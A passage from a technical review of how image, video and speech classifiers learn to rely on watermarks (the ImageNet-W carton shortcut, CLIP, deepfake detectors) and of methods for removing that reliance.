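| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | −26.7 | +40 | 7.56 |
| Large vision transformer | 79.6 | −6.2 | +34 | 0.82 |
| MAE, huge transformer | 86.9 | −3.5 | +30 | 0.43 |
| SWAG, huge transformer | 88.5 | −3.1 | +18 | 0.35 |
| CLIP, OpenAI's data | 76.5 | −4.4 | +12 | 0.01 |
| CLIP, LAION-400M | 72.7 | −4.9 | +12 | 0.03 |
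| CLIP, 2 billion LAION images | 77.9 | −3.6 | +16 | 0.03 |

Li and colleagues tested 32 models, and all of them lost accuracy overall but gained accuracy on cartons. They report an average overall drop of 10.7 points for the shorter list of models in their main results. The average drop across all 32 is about 9.1 points.

The Carton Gap depends on only 50 pictures, so each picture is worth two points, and small differences between models probably don't mean much. The shortcut itself looks well established. When Li and colleagues repeated the experiment on ImageNetV2, a newer test set for the same classes, ResNet-50's overall drop was almost the same, at 26.1 points. The Carton Gap was 70 points, but from only ten carton images.

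### Which text does the damage

Any text that obscures part of an image could cause a drop in accuracy, so Li and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on the same pictures with other watermarks.

| Watermark | IN-W Gap (points) | Carton Gap (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chinese, "shortcut" three times | −26.64 | +40 |
| Chinese, "one two three four five six" | −6.12 | +22 |
| Korean, "shortcut" twice | −12.30 | +34 |
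| Japanese, "shortcut" | −2.66 | +18 |
| English, "shortcut" | −6.39 | +8 |
| English, first twelve letters of the alphabet | −5.54 | +4 |
| Arabic, "shortcut" | −7.79 | +4 |

The Carton Gap follows the look of the script quite well. It is large for Chinese, Korean and Japanese and small for English and Arabic. The network can use the watermark without interpreting its text, since the word "shortcut" has nothing to do with boxes. Li and colleagues conclude that the presence of a watermark matters rather than its content.

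A watermark's effect depends on the shapes of its characters, not their meaning. The Chinese numbers one to six reduced accuracy by 6 points, about as much as English text, while the characters for "shortcut" reduced it by 26.7 points. Li and colleagues think this is because the numbers have simpler shapes. They chose the "shortcut" text for ImageNet-W partly because it had the largest effect and partly because it looks most like the watermarks in the training images. The 26.7-point drop is therefore close to a worst case, and a typical Chinese watermark on a web photo might reduce accuracy much less.

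### Where the lost pictures go

ResNet-50 probably assigned many of the 13,000 lost pictures to classes other than "carton". The average probability of "carton" rose by 7.56 points. If the network had switched to "carton" on all the lost pictures, which made up 26.7% of the total, its average confidence in that answer could have been at most 28%. A class can rank first with a probability that low when there are 1,000 classes, but that is unlikely to be typical.

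The CLIP models' accuracy fell by around 4 points, but their average probability for "carton" rose by only 0.01 to 0.03 points, so hardly any of their new mistakes can be "carton" predictions. The watermark might have covered something important in the newly misclassified images or made the models favor some other class.

The two gaps can even move in opposite directions. Li and colleagues tested two versions of each of four SWAG networks, one with only the final layer trained on ImageNet and one with the whole network trained on it. For all four, the second version lost less accuracy overall (3.1 to 5.4 points, compared with 4.9 to 7.7) but gained more on cartons (18 to 30 points, compared with 6 to 22). This fits the idea that the carton rule comes largely from ImageNet's training images, since the networks that learned more from those images relied on the rule more. However, each comparison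 rests on a difference of only three to seven carton pictures, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

### Watermarks in LAION

CLIP never trained on ImageNet's labels, so its result needs another explanation. Li and colleagues also found watermarked carton images in LAION, a collection of web images and captions. They describe this as the first real-world example of a shortcut in the billion-image datasets used for large general-purpose models.

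The explanation is plausible because a factory's photo of a box is likely to appear on the web with a caption about boxes, so a model that learns to match pictures with captions could associate the watermark with the word "carton". More data wouldn't remove this correlation if the additional photos came from the same kinds of websites.

However, the evidence is weaker than for ImageNet, because it consists of example images with no estimate of how common they are. Retraining CLIP without those images would be a direct test, but it would be expensive. OpenAI hasn't published CLIP's training images, so LAION provides only indirect evidence of what the original model was trained on.

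A comparison between two CLIP models of the same size provides limited evidence. On the 50 carton images, adding the watermark raised the average probability of "carton" by 13.76 points in the model trained on LAION-400M, but by only 1.75 points in OpenAI's model. However, accuracy rose by 12 points in both, which is six images. The largest accuracy gain overall was 16 points, or eight images.

A model could also learn to connect text with cartons without watermarks, because real boxes often have text printed on them. This can't explain much of ResNet-50's result, because English text had so little effect on that model. It could explain more of CLIP's smaller gain, and testing CLIP with watermarks in other scripts would help separate the two explanations.

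### Classes other than cartons

If many of the lost pictures went to other classes, some of those classes should also respond to Chinese text. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) looked for such classes. They took 1,000 sample images from ImageNet and removed two that already had Chinese watermarks. They then made four marked copies of the remaining 998, one each with Chinese characters, Latin characters, Hindi characters and digits. Each watermark was a random string of seven symbols at a random position. For the three scripts, they drew the symbols from the 20 most common characters.

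They ran all the pictures through 20 networks trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to recent transformers. For each class, they measured how well its score separates marked pictures from unmarked ones. If $s(x)$ is the score for "broom", the measure starts from the probability that a random marked picture has a higher broom score than a random unmarked one:

$$A = \Pr\big[s(x_{\text{marked}}) > s(x_{\text{unmarked}})\big], \qquad d = \max(A,\, 1 - A)$$

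$A$ is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. A value of 0.5 means that the watermark makes no difference to the ranking, and 1 means that every marked picture scores higher than every unmarked one. A value near 0 means that the watermark reliably lowers the score, which is as informative as a value near 1, so $d$ treats both directions alike.

Chinese watermarks produced much higher values than the other three kinds. Besides "carton", the affected classes included "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". Nearly all the networks had some sensitive classes, and GoogLeNet, a convolutional network from 2014, had the most, with 285 of 1,000. For some classes, the watermark consistently lowered the score, so the network had in effect learned that pictures without Chinese text were more likely to belong to them.

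Monitors, brooms, aprons and safes are all sold online, so a likely explanation is that sellers put their names on product photos, as the carton factories did. Counting the watermarks in each class's training images would test this.

The other kinds of text produced the strongest responses in different classes, including "web site" and "book jacket", where text is a good cue. Bykov and colleagues therefore treat sensitivity to Chinese characters as a fault, but not sensitivity to text in general. The distinction isn't completely clear, because monitors often show text too, but it's hard to think of a good reason for the "broom" class to depend on Chinese characters.

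### A changed score is not always a changed answer

The figure of 285 classes is easy to misread. It doesn't mean that a Chinese watermark makes GoogLeNet predict 285 wrong classes.

Suppose the broom scores of unmarked pictures follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a watermark adds 2 to every score. Then $A$ is about 0.92, so the broom score is very sensitive to the watermark. But if a clear picture of a hen has a hen score of 12 and the watermark raises its broom score from 0 to 2, the network still classifies it as a hen, and the probability of "broom" stays below 0.01%.

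If a watermark lowered all 1,000 scores by the same amount, every class would count as sensitive, because $d$ ignores the direction of the change. But the probabilities would stay the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Real watermarks surely don't shift every score equally, but a shift common to many classes could account for part of the 285.

The measure can miss watermark effects as well. A watermark that changes the prediction for only a small share of pictures might hardly affect $A$. Bykov and colleagues also used common Chinese characters, many of which have simple shapes, and simple shapes had less effect on ResNet-50 in Li and colleagues' tests.

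Bykov and colleagues suggest that these sensitive classes may explain the drop in accuracy on ImageNet-W. The two studies are consistent, since one found many wrong answers that probably aren't "carton" and the other found classes that those answers could be. A list of the classes that networks predicted for ImageNet-W pictures would show whether the explanation is right.

Their second concern is that a classifier can inherit a watermark detector from a network trained for a different task. Developers often take a network trained on ImageNet, keep its layers, and train only a new final layer for their own task. In several networks, including DenseNet-161 and ResNet-18, a few of the numbers in the representation separated marked from unmarked pictures with $d$ above 0.95. Bykov and colleagues found that leaving out the most sensitive numbers reduces the risk of inheriting a detector.

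### Do newer models still do this?

Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that watermarks and other text on images still mislead some models, but none of the studies discussed here repeated the carton test.

*SwordBench* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) adapted ImageNet-W to ten classes and used English class names as watermarks. The researchers trained small classifiers on top of three large image models, which they left unchanged. Each training picture had its own class name written on it, so a tractor was marked "tractor". At test time, the researchers wrote the name of a different class on the picture.

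The table shows how many percentage points accuracy dropped for the two combinations the researchers selected as the most harmful. SigLIP 2, a 2025 Google model, learns from pictures paired with text, as CLIP does, while DINOv2 learns from pictures alone.

| Picture and watermark | CLIP | SigLIP 2 | DINOv2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cat marked "husky" | 42 | 16 | 0 |
| Goldfish marked "church" | 24 | 12 | 0 |

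We can't infer from these numbers whether the models learned a watermark rule from the web, because the researchers deliberately taught the classifiers to use watermarks. All three classifiers had training pictures on which the watermark revealed the correct answer, but only the two built on text-trained models were misled by the wrong word. Zaigrajew and colleagues think DINOv2 never learned to use text because its training didn't require it. If so, this is a different problem from the carton shortcut. ResNet-50 responds to the look of Chinese characters without reading them, while CLIP can probably read "husky" and treat it as a description of the picture.

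Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, found that CLIP represents two pictures of garbage trucks as similar partly because both have a text logo in the lower left corner. A classifier built on CLIP distinguished eight kinds of truck with 85.0% accuracy, which fell to 80.5% when the researchers added a logo to every picture. SimCLR and another model trained without text relied on the truck itself instead.

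Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, studied models on the original ImageNet pictures. A vision transformer cuts a picture into small patches, 196 of them in this case, and can still classify it if one is missing. The researchers removed each patch in turn and recorded how far the probability of the correct class fell. They then compared the most important patch outside the object's bounding box (a rectangle drawn around the object) with the most important one inside it:

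$$\text{M-TSI} = \frac{\max_{k\ \text{outside}} \Delta_k}{\max_{k\ \text{inside}} \Delta_k}$$

Here $\Delta_k$ is the fall in probability when patch $k$ is missing. A ratio above 1 means that the most influential patch isn't part of the object. In some classes, many images had ratios above 1 across several models, and watermarks were a common cause. Two transformers with the same design could also differ a lot depending on their training.

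This method would probably miss the carton watermark, though. The watermark runs across the carton, so most of it lies inside the bounding box and counts as part of the object. It also covers many patches, so removing one leaves the rest of the text in place.

In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) examined several versions of CLIP and found over 220 failures of four kinds, including those caused by text in the picture and by misleading visual correlations. Zero-shot CLIP resisted misleading correlations better than ordinary classifiers trained on CLIP's representations, but handled text in pictures worse. Larger versions did better on both.

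The newer results don't show that the problem has gone away, and they don't quantify how strongly current models rely on the watermark to predict "carton". Nothing in ordinary training would stop a new network from learning this shortcut from the same carton pictures. In Li and colleagues' tests, larger models and more data usually reduced the effect but never removed it.

### Text on chest X-rays

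The same kind of mistake can affect a medical diagnosis, where it could do more harm than a wrong "carton" label. Kauffmann and colleagues recreated the shortage of scans from infected patients early in the COVID-19 pandemic. They combined 2,597 older chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, taken before the disease existed, with 535 from a public GitHub collection that included COVID-19 cases. They computed representations of the X-rays with PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, and trained a classifier on them to detect COVID-19.

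The classifier's accuracy was 88.6%, averaged equally over patients with and without the disease, but it differed greatly between the two sources. The classifier got all the older scans right. On the GitHub scans, its accuracy was 75.2%, and it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the patients who didn't have it.

To find out why, Kauffmann and colleagues used a method that shows which parts of two images make a model treat them as similar. For pairs of COVID-19 scans, those parts were text annotations rather than the lungs. The researchers conclude that this reliance on text makes it hard for the classifier to tell infected from uninfected patients within the GitHub collection.

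The text may not be the whole explanation. All the infected patients came from the GitHub collection, so anything that distinguished its scans from the older ones would have helped the classifier in training, as with the pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise hospitals. A doctor would have the same problem whichever cue the classifier used, because the scans that need a diagnosis would come from a mixture of sources, and knowing the source wouldn't reveal who was ill.

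Stronger evidence comes from changing the suspected cue, as ImageNet-W does for cartons. Dreyer and colleagues tested a skin cancer classifier built on another medical version of CLIP. They suspected that it took a red background tint as a sign that a mole was harmless. When they made the pictures redder, the share of melanomas it detected fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while its accuracy on harmless moles and other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%.

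## Removing a classifier's reliance on watermarks

A developer who knows about the carton watermark can change the training pictures so that the watermark no longer predicts a label, or change the network so that it no longer uses the watermark. Both can weaken the shortcut a lot, but shortcuts that nobody knows about are much harder to remove.

### Changing the training pictures

The obvious remedy is to delete the watermarked images. This should be manageable for the "carton" class alone, since a class has only about 1,300 training images. But Bykov and colleagues found that classes such as "broom" and "monitor" also respond to Chinese text, and checking every class would mean looking at about 1.3 million images. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues searched ImageNet for many kinds of misleading features and concluded that relabelling all the affected classes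 wasn't feasible. They didn't test how much deletion would help.

The developer can instead add watermarks to pictures in every class. Suppose 10% of carton pictures have a watermark and no other pictures do. If the developer adds watermarks to a random half of the pictures in each of the 1,000 classes, 55% of carton pictures and 50% of other pictures will have one. The probability that a watermarked picture shows a carton then falls from 100% to 0.11%, barely above the 0.1% for any picture.

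Li and colleagues, who made the ImageNet-W test, retrained only the final layer of ResNet-50 on both original and watermarked pictures. They made the watermarks from random Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters, and varied their number, size and position so that they wouldn't be identical to the one in the test. After retraining, the drop in accuracy on ImageNet-W shrank from 25.4 points to 5.8, and the rise in accuracy on cartons shrank from 30 points to 14. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than 0.1 points.

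An untreated ResNet-50 loses about six points when the watermark is in English, so much of the remaining drop may come from text covering part of the picture. But the 14-point rise on cartons suggests that some of the shortcut survives. *The Watermark Shortcut* (2026) reports that the same approach works for sound, where marking half of each class stopped a fake-speech detector from relying on watermarks.

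### Taking the watermark out of the representation

Retraining the final layer leaves the watermark detector inside the network, where another developer could inherit it. Bykov and colleagues tried removing the detector's output instead. They used DenseNet-161, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, to turn each picture into a list of 2,208 numbers. They ranked these numbers by how well each separated pictures with Chinese watermarks from pictures without them, and left out those most sensitive to the watermarks. Then they trained a new final layer on the remaining numbers, using Caltech-256, a collection of photos with 256 classes.

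Leaving out 0.5% of the numbers (about 11) clearly reduced the new classes' sensitivity to Chinese text. Leaving out up to 10% (about 220) reduced it further without significantly affecting accuracy.

Accuracy probably holds up because many of the numbers carry overlapping information. For the same reason, some information about the watermark could remain, spread across numbers that each respond to it only weakly. The practical benefit is unclear because Bykov and colleagues measured how class scores responded to watermarks, not how many predictions changed.

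A watermark can also correspond to a combination of numbers instead of any single one. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, looked for such combinations in VGG16, an older convolutional network. They took the outputs $a$ of one of its convolutional layers for 500 training pictures of cartons. For each picture, they also computed a vector $c$ that estimates how strongly the carton score responds to each output. They then divided the space of outputs into four perpendicular subspaces, chosen so that each contributes strongly to the carton score in some pictures. The contribution of subspace $k$ is

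$$R_k = (U_k^{\top} a)^{\top}(U_k^{\top} c)$$

where the columns of $U_k$ are the directions that make up the subspace. Heatmaps showed that one of the four subspaces mostly responded to the Chinese characters. Its contribution separated pictures that had the watermark from pictures that didn't with an AUC of 0.909, where 0.5 is chance.

To remove the watermark's influence, Chormai and colleagues subtracted this subspace's contribution from the carton score whenever it was above its average for carton pictures:

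$$f_{\text{new}} = f - \max(0,\; R_k - \bar R_k)$$

They tested the subtraction on cartons and four classes that VGG16 tends to confuse with them: crates, envelopes, packets and safes. Adding Chinese watermarks to a quarter of the non-carton pictures reduced accuracy from about 82% to 76%. The subtraction recovered 3.6 points, while retraining the final layer on watermarked pictures recovered 4.8. If the test used all 50 validation pictures from each class, the two methods differ by only three pictures out of 250.

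The subtraction needs no retraining and no artificially watermarked pictures, but a person still has to look at the heatmaps and recognise the watermark. It also corrects only the carton score, so it wouldn't help when the watermark makes the classifier label a picture "broom".

A simpler method removes a single direction. If $v$ is a vector of length 1 that points from unmarked representations towards marked ones, the developer replaces each representation $h$ with

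$$h' = h - (v^{\top}h)\,v$$

Zaigrajew and colleagues compared 16 ways of finding $v$, using English class names as watermarks, and measured how much of the accuracy loss remained after removal. One method trains a linear classifier to detect the watermark and uses its weights as $v$. Another uses the difference between the average representations of marked and unmarked images. With Google's SigLIP model and pictures of goldfish marked "church", the first method left 69% of the loss and the second left 19%, even though the second method's direction was worse at detecting the watermark. For cats marked "husky", the figures were 39% and 11%. This may be because a detector needs only one reliable sign of a watermark, whereas removal has to undo everything the watermark changed.

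### When fixing one shortcut makes another worse

ImageNet classifiers also rely on texture and background. Li and colleagues tested a standard remedy for each. Texture augmentation repaints the training images in the style of various paintings, which changes their textures but keeps the shapes. Background augmentation cuts out the object and pastes it onto a background from an image of another class.

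The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, when Li and colleagues retrained ResNet-50's final layer with each remedy. Values closer to zero are better. "Repainted" is the change on repainted photos, "renditions" is the change on pictures such as drawings, and "background" is the change when an object moves from a background typical of its class to a random one. The last row is their own method, explained below.

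| Remedy | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-W | Cartons with watermark | Repainted | Renditions | Background |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 76.39 | −25.40 | +30 | −69.43 | −56.22 | −5.19 |
| Watermark augmentation | 76.32 | −5.78 | +14 | −69.31 | −56.22 | −5.34 |
| Texture augmentation | 75.94 | −25.93 | +36 | −63.99 | −53.24 | −5.66 |
| Background augmentation | 76.03 | −25.01 | +36 | −68.41 | −54.51 | −4.67 |
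| Last Layer Ensemble | 76.25 | −6.18 | +10 | −61.00 | −54.89 | −3.82 |

Each augmentation reduced reliance on the shortcut it targeted but worsened at least one result for another shortcut. Li and colleagues compare this to the game Whac-A-Mole. They offer a plausible explanation for the watermark results. Repainting keeps the outlines of the characters and sometimes makes them stand out more. Background augmentation keeps the watermark because it lies on top of the carton and moves with it.

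But these side effects are small. The increase from 30 to 36 points on cartons amounts to three pictures out of 50. Background augmentation slightly reduced the overall drop on ImageNet-W, and watermark augmentation worsened the background figure by only 0.15 points.

The evidence is much stronger on UrbanCars, a dataset that Li and colleagues built for this purpose. Each picture shows a car, and the task is to tell city types, such as sedans, from country types, such as pickup trucks. In the training pictures, the background and an extra object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the type of car 95% of the time. An ordinary network's accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points when only the background was misleading, 11 when only the object was, and 69 when both were.

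Li and colleagues then used group DRO, a training method that gives more weight to whichever group of pictures the network performs worst on. When they grouped pictures by the extra object but not the background, the drop from a misleading object shrank from 11.0 points to 0.5, but the drop from a misleading background grew from 15.4 to 31.4. When they grouped by background instead, the background drop shrank from 14.6 to 4.2, but the object drop grew from 11.3 to 26.9.

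Group DRO needs labels for the shortcut. Just Train Twice (JTT) tries to do without them by relying on what a network learns first, as CBD does against backdoors. It trains a reference network briefly, then trains a second network with extra weight on the pictures that the first got wrong. On UrbanCars, the length of the brief training determined which shortcut it treated:

| Method | Drop, misleading background | Drop, misleading object |
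|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | 15.3 | 11.2 |
| JTT, reference trained for one epoch | 8.1 | 13.3 |
| JTT, reference trained for two epochs | 23.3 | 5.3 |

After one epoch, the network's predictions matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were around 71%. A method that uses only one early snapshot of a network can therefore treat one shortcut and miss another.

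### Why the other shortcut seems to get stronger

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains the effect with a simple linear model in which each cue casts a weighted vote for or against the correct label. The classifier is right if the total is positive:

$$M = s_{\text{object}} + \sum_{\text{helpful}} s_j - \sum_{\text{misleading}} s_j$$

The sums include only the shortcuts the developer hasn't removed. In one version of the model, a shortcut that matches the label in a fraction $\rho$ of the training images has weight $\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$, which is about 2.9 when $\rho = 0.95$.

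Suppose the object has a weight of 3, the background 4 and the watermark 2. If the background is misleading but the watermark points to the right class, the total is $3 + 2 - 4 = 1$, and the classifier is right. Removing the watermark's contribution leaves $3 - 4 = -1$, so the classifier is now wrong. The background's weight is unchanged, but the classifier has lost the second shortcut that compensated for it.

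If the background and watermark are both misleading, the total is $3 - 4 - 2 = -3$ before the remedy and $-1$ afterwards, which is still wrong but closer to zero. In this model, removing a shortcut can harm some groups of pictures but never lowers accuracy on the worst group. The developer doesn't always have to remove every shortcut. Removing the background shortcut alone would be enough here, because the object's weight of 3 outweighs the watermark's 2.

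Alavi tested this on photos of land birds and water birds, with a background that matched the label in 95% of training pictures and a "© PHOTOSTOCK" watermark that matched it in 90%. Removing one shortcut lowered accuracy on pictures where only the other was misleading, from 97.3% to 93.5% after removing the background shortcut and from 91.9% to 86.2% after removing the watermark shortcut. But accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 66.5% to 93.4% without the background shortcut, 85.8% without the watermark shortcut, and 98.2% without either. A partial remedy can therefore be worthwhile if the developer checks which pictures it makes worse.

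### One final layer for each shortcut

Li and colleagues designed Last Layer Ensemble to treat several shortcuts at once. Simply mixing all the augmented pictures together can work badly, because an augmentation that helps with one shortcut may interfere with another. Their method therefore trains four final layers on top of the same network: one each for original, watermarked, repainted and background-swapped pictures. A fifth layer learns to recognise which kind of picture it is looking at. If it gives kind $d$ a probability of $p(d \mid x)$, the final score for class $c$ is, in effect,

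$$s_c(x) = \sum_d p(d \mid x)\, s_c^{(d)}(x)$$

For a watermarked picture of a hen, most of the weight should go to the layer trained on watermarked pictures of every class. In that layer's training data, a watermark was not evidence of a carton, because pictures of every class had one.

As the table of remedies shows, the method improved on ordinary retraining in every test of a shortcut and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.14 points. It also worked on a vision transformer, where it reduced the rise in accuracy on cartons from 24 points to 6 and the overall drop in accuracy on ImageNet-W from 4.6 points to 2.5. On UrbanCars, the drop when both shortcuts were misleading fell from 69.2 points to 5.9 when Li and colleagues trained the whole network, but only to 43.3 when they kept the earlier layers fixed.

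The separate layers add fairly little for watermarks. With a single final layer trained on all four kinds of picture, the drop on ImageNet-W was 6.7 points, compared with 6.2 for the full method, and the rise on cartons was 18 points, compared with 10. The separate layers helped more with texture. If separate layers are used, the weighting matters, because with a plain average the ImageNet-W drop was 17.8 points.

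These tests also favour the method because they resemble its training. The method trains on repainted photos, and when it was tested on repainted photos, the drop shrank by 8.4 points. On renditions, which it had not trained on, the drop shrank by only 1.3 points. Likewise, the training watermarks and the test watermark all use East Asian characters, so training on them might not protect against the marks in *MiMu* (2025), which gives each class its own copyright word or web address.

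### Looking for unknown shortcuts

All these remedies depend on someone knowing about the mark, or at least recognising it. More data of the same kind doesn't always remove that need. If every training picture of a carton had a watermark and no other picture did, no one could tell from the data alone whether the label referred to the carton or the watermark. Li and colleagues therefore limited their method to known types of shortcut. Finding other types requires outside information, usually a person's judgement about what belongs to the object.

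Neuhaus and colleagues searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for shortcuts with only about 13 hours of human labelling. A classifier's score for "hummingbird" is a weighted sum of the numbers in its representation of an image. For every training picture of a hummingbird, they multiplied each number by its weight. They then looked for the directions in which these products varied most, much as spectral signatures does to find poisoned images. One such direction corresponded to bird feeders.

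For each class, the procedure selected ten promising directions. For each direction, it showed a person the five training pictures with the strongest response and an artificial picture generated to increase that response. The person marked a direction as misleading if the pictures consistently showed something other than the object. After a second person checked the results, the procedure had found 322 misleading features in 230 classes, including graffiti for freight cars and eucalyptus leaves for koalas.

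Like Kang and colleagues' method, the procedure would probably miss the carton watermark, because it looks for features that lie mainly outside the object.

The test set Spurious ImageNet covers 100 of the features. For each one, it has 75 real photos that contain the feature but not the object, such as a feeder without a hummingbird. A classifier's score is the probability that it gives a picture of a hummingbird a higher hummingbird rating than a picture from this set, averaged over the 100 classes. A perfect classifier would score 1. A vision transformer trained only on the standard 1,000 classes scored 0.850, and one trained first on a larger version of ImageNet scored 0.917. The set includes only photos that fooled at least two of four classifiers, so the scores are better for comparing models than for estimating how often they fail in ordinary use.

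SpuFix uses the same directions to reduce this reliance without retraining. It subtracts a misleading feature's contribution from the class score whenever that contribution is positive. This raised the score of the network used in the search from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its accuracy by 0.6 points. SpuFix can also be applied to other networks, but the gains were smaller. The transformer's score, for example, rose only from 0.850 to 0.859.

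Some newer methods need less access to the classifier. *UNBOX* (2026) describes a search that uses only the classifier's output probabilities. The search repeatedly changes a text prompt for an image generator to find pictures that the classifier assigns to a class with high confidence. The words in the best prompts suggest which cues the classifier uses.

Alavi's method, MD-PEEL, first compares pictures that the classifier gets wrong or barely right with those it gets right most confidently. A vision-language model describes both groups, and a language model uses the differences to guess what affects the classifier's scores, such as a watermark. The method then tests each guess by editing the pictures, and retrains the classifier on the edits that change its scores.

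On the bird photos, MD-PEEL identified both the background and the watermark, though in one run it found the watermark only after dealing with the background. Using exact edits, it raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.5% to 98.0%. But the language model chose these edits from a short list that already included removing the watermark, so MD-PEEL didn't discover the watermark fully independently.

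When an image generator made the edits, accuracy on the worst group was only 78.9%. Across the benchmarks where Alavi could check the true background, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits had changed it. Edits that change the object are worse than edits that leave the background unchanged, because they make the original label wrong. With only the background shortcut treated, accuracy on the worst group fell from 93.4% to 63.4% when 5% of the edits swapped in the wrong kind of bird.

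ResNet-50's reliance on a watermark to recognise cartons might be fairly easy to find from its mistakes. It misses about half of the cartons without the watermark, and comparing those images with the training cartons it recognises most confidently could reveal the Chinese text.

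## Marks added to training data on purpose

Some marks in training data were added on purpose. AI companies mark the pictures and recordings that their models generate so that people can tell where they came from. Dataset owners add marks to show later who trained on their data. People who don't want their photos used for training can add marks that make the photos much less useful for it. The AI companies don't intend their marks to change how any classifier behaves, but the marks can do so.

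### Watermarks on AI-generated media

A provenance watermark is a visible or hidden mark that shows where a piece of media came from, such as an AI model. *Reject and Report* (2026) notes that Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable format. Google puts its invisible SynthID watermark on all its AI-generated images, according to *SynthID-Image* (2025).

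Software that checks for a particular watermark can't identify fakes that never had the watermark or have lost it. Developers therefore also train classifiers, called detectors, to tell real media from fake using traces that generators leave behind.

If the fakes in the training data have a watermark and the real examples don't, the watermark predicts "fake" perfectly. A detector that learns this rule could miss a fake without a watermark and flag a real photo that has one. The rule is also easier to exploit than most accidental shortcuts, because people can often add or remove watermarks.

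Research on images has mostly measured how watermarks affect existing detectors. Wu, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Watermarks Bugs for Deepfake Detectors?*, tested three detectors on real and fake faces, with and without invisible watermarks. Without watermarks, the detectors caught 21%, 53% and 28% of the fakes. A watermark called SepMark lowered these figures to 15%, 28% and 24%, and two other watermarks also lowered all three. Accuracy on real faces stayed above 98%.

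The watermarks made fakes look more real, the opposite of what would happen if detectors treated a watermark as a sign of a fake. Wu and colleagues suggest that the watermark overlaps with the traces of forgery, and that detectors treat anything without those traces as real. To fix this, they train the watermarking software further so that its marks push detectors towards the right answer. This helps detectors already in use but makes their answers depend even more on the watermark.

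Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust deepfake detector against deep image watermarking*, found a similar decline in three networks trained on unmarked faces when half or all of the test images had watermarks. Those networks could not have learned to associate watermarks with fakes, because none of their training images had a watermark.

In *Beyond Generation* (2026), Google's Gemini model judged images it had generated itself. The SynthID watermark affected its confidence, but Gemini still recognised every image as AI-generated after the researchers removed all the marks. A strong detector may therefore use a watermark without needing it. That result covers only generated images, so it doesn't show what happens when someone adds a watermark to a real photo.

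### Detectors trained on marked videos

In *RobustSora*, Wang, Liu and Sun (2025) trained detectors of AI-generated video on data that included watermarks. The training set had 2,400 real videos and 2,800 from five AI generators, including OpenAI's Sora 2, which adds a visible watermark. They then tested the detectors on 700 other generated videos with the watermarks erased and 600 other real videos with a Sora 2 watermark pasted on.

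All ten detectors caught fewer fakes without the watermarks, with drops of 3.7 to 9.4 percentage points. The pasted watermark lowered accuracy on real videos by 6.4 to 9.0 points for eight of the detectors. For the other two, the change was small enough to be due to chance.

Erasing a watermark means filling in part of the picture, which could itself cause detection errors. To check this, Wang and colleagues filled in an unmarked patch of the same size and left the watermark alone. Six detectors lost at most 2 points, compared with 5.5 to 9.1 when the watermark was erased. The loss from erasing the watermark also varied by generator. In the four detectors checked, it was 11 to 14 points for Sora 2, whose watermark is prominent, and about 3 to 6 points for Pika and Open-Sora 2, whose marks were weaker or partly absent.

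It's less clear how much of this is a learned shortcut. One of the ten detectors, D3, needs no training, so it can't have learned a shortcut. It still lost 6.6 points when the watermark was removed and 7.5 when it was added to real videos. Watermarks must therefore also affect some detectors more directly, perhaps by changing the motion measurements that D3 uses. Testing detectors trained on unmarked fakes would have helped separate the two effects.

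Retraining provides the best evidence that the detectors learned a shortcut. When Wang and colleagues added fakes with erased watermarks and real videos with pasted watermarks to the training data, the two strongest detectors regained 3.4 to 3.8 points. The researchers put the remaining gap at 3 to 4 points, but the gap in their figures is about 5, so retraining recovered only about two-fifths of the loss.

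### A controlled experiment on speech

Müller and Debus make the missing comparison in *The Watermark Shortcut*, but for speech instead of images. They trained two detectors of fake speech on the same recordings with the same settings. For one detector, they first added an inaudible watermark called PerTh to every fake training clip but to none of the genuine ones. PerTh comes from Resemble AI, where Müller works, and the company's speech generator, Chatterbox, adds it by default.

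The table shows the equal error rate (EER) in percent, averaged over three runs. The EER is the error rate at the threshold where the detector misses the same share of fakes as it wrongly flags of genuine clips. Lower is better, and guessing gives 50%.

| Test recordings | Trained on unmarked fakes | Trained on marked fakes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Only the fakes marked | 10.7 | 0.7 |
| Nothing marked | 13.8 | 31.2 |
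| Only the genuine clips marked | 16.4 | 74.6 |
| Everything marked | 12.9 | 17.4 |
| Different dataset (ASVspoof 2021), nothing marked | 14.3 | 23.0 |
| Different dataset (In-the-Wild), nothing marked | 18.7 | 27.4 |

In the first row, the detector trained on marked fakes looks almost perfect. A developer who tested it on data like its training data would see only this row. When the watermark is absent, its error rate is more than twice that of the other detector. When only the genuine clips have the watermark, it does worse than guessing, because it tends to rate them more likely to be fake than the actual fakes.

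At its ordinary threshold, the detector missed 80% of the unmarked fakes and flagged 58% of the genuine clips once they had the watermark, compared with 37% and 0.3% for the other detector. The EER can hide these false alarms because it lets the threshold move. It was only 17.4% when every clip was marked, since the fakes still scored higher than the genuine clips.

The watermark alone can't explain this, because the EER of the detector trained on unmarked fakes varied by less than six points across the first four rows. Müller and Debus got the same pattern with two other network designs. Every fake in the training data had the mark, so the missed fakes fit Barni and colleagues' warning that a model may learn to treat a trigger as necessary.

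### A commercial detector and a repair

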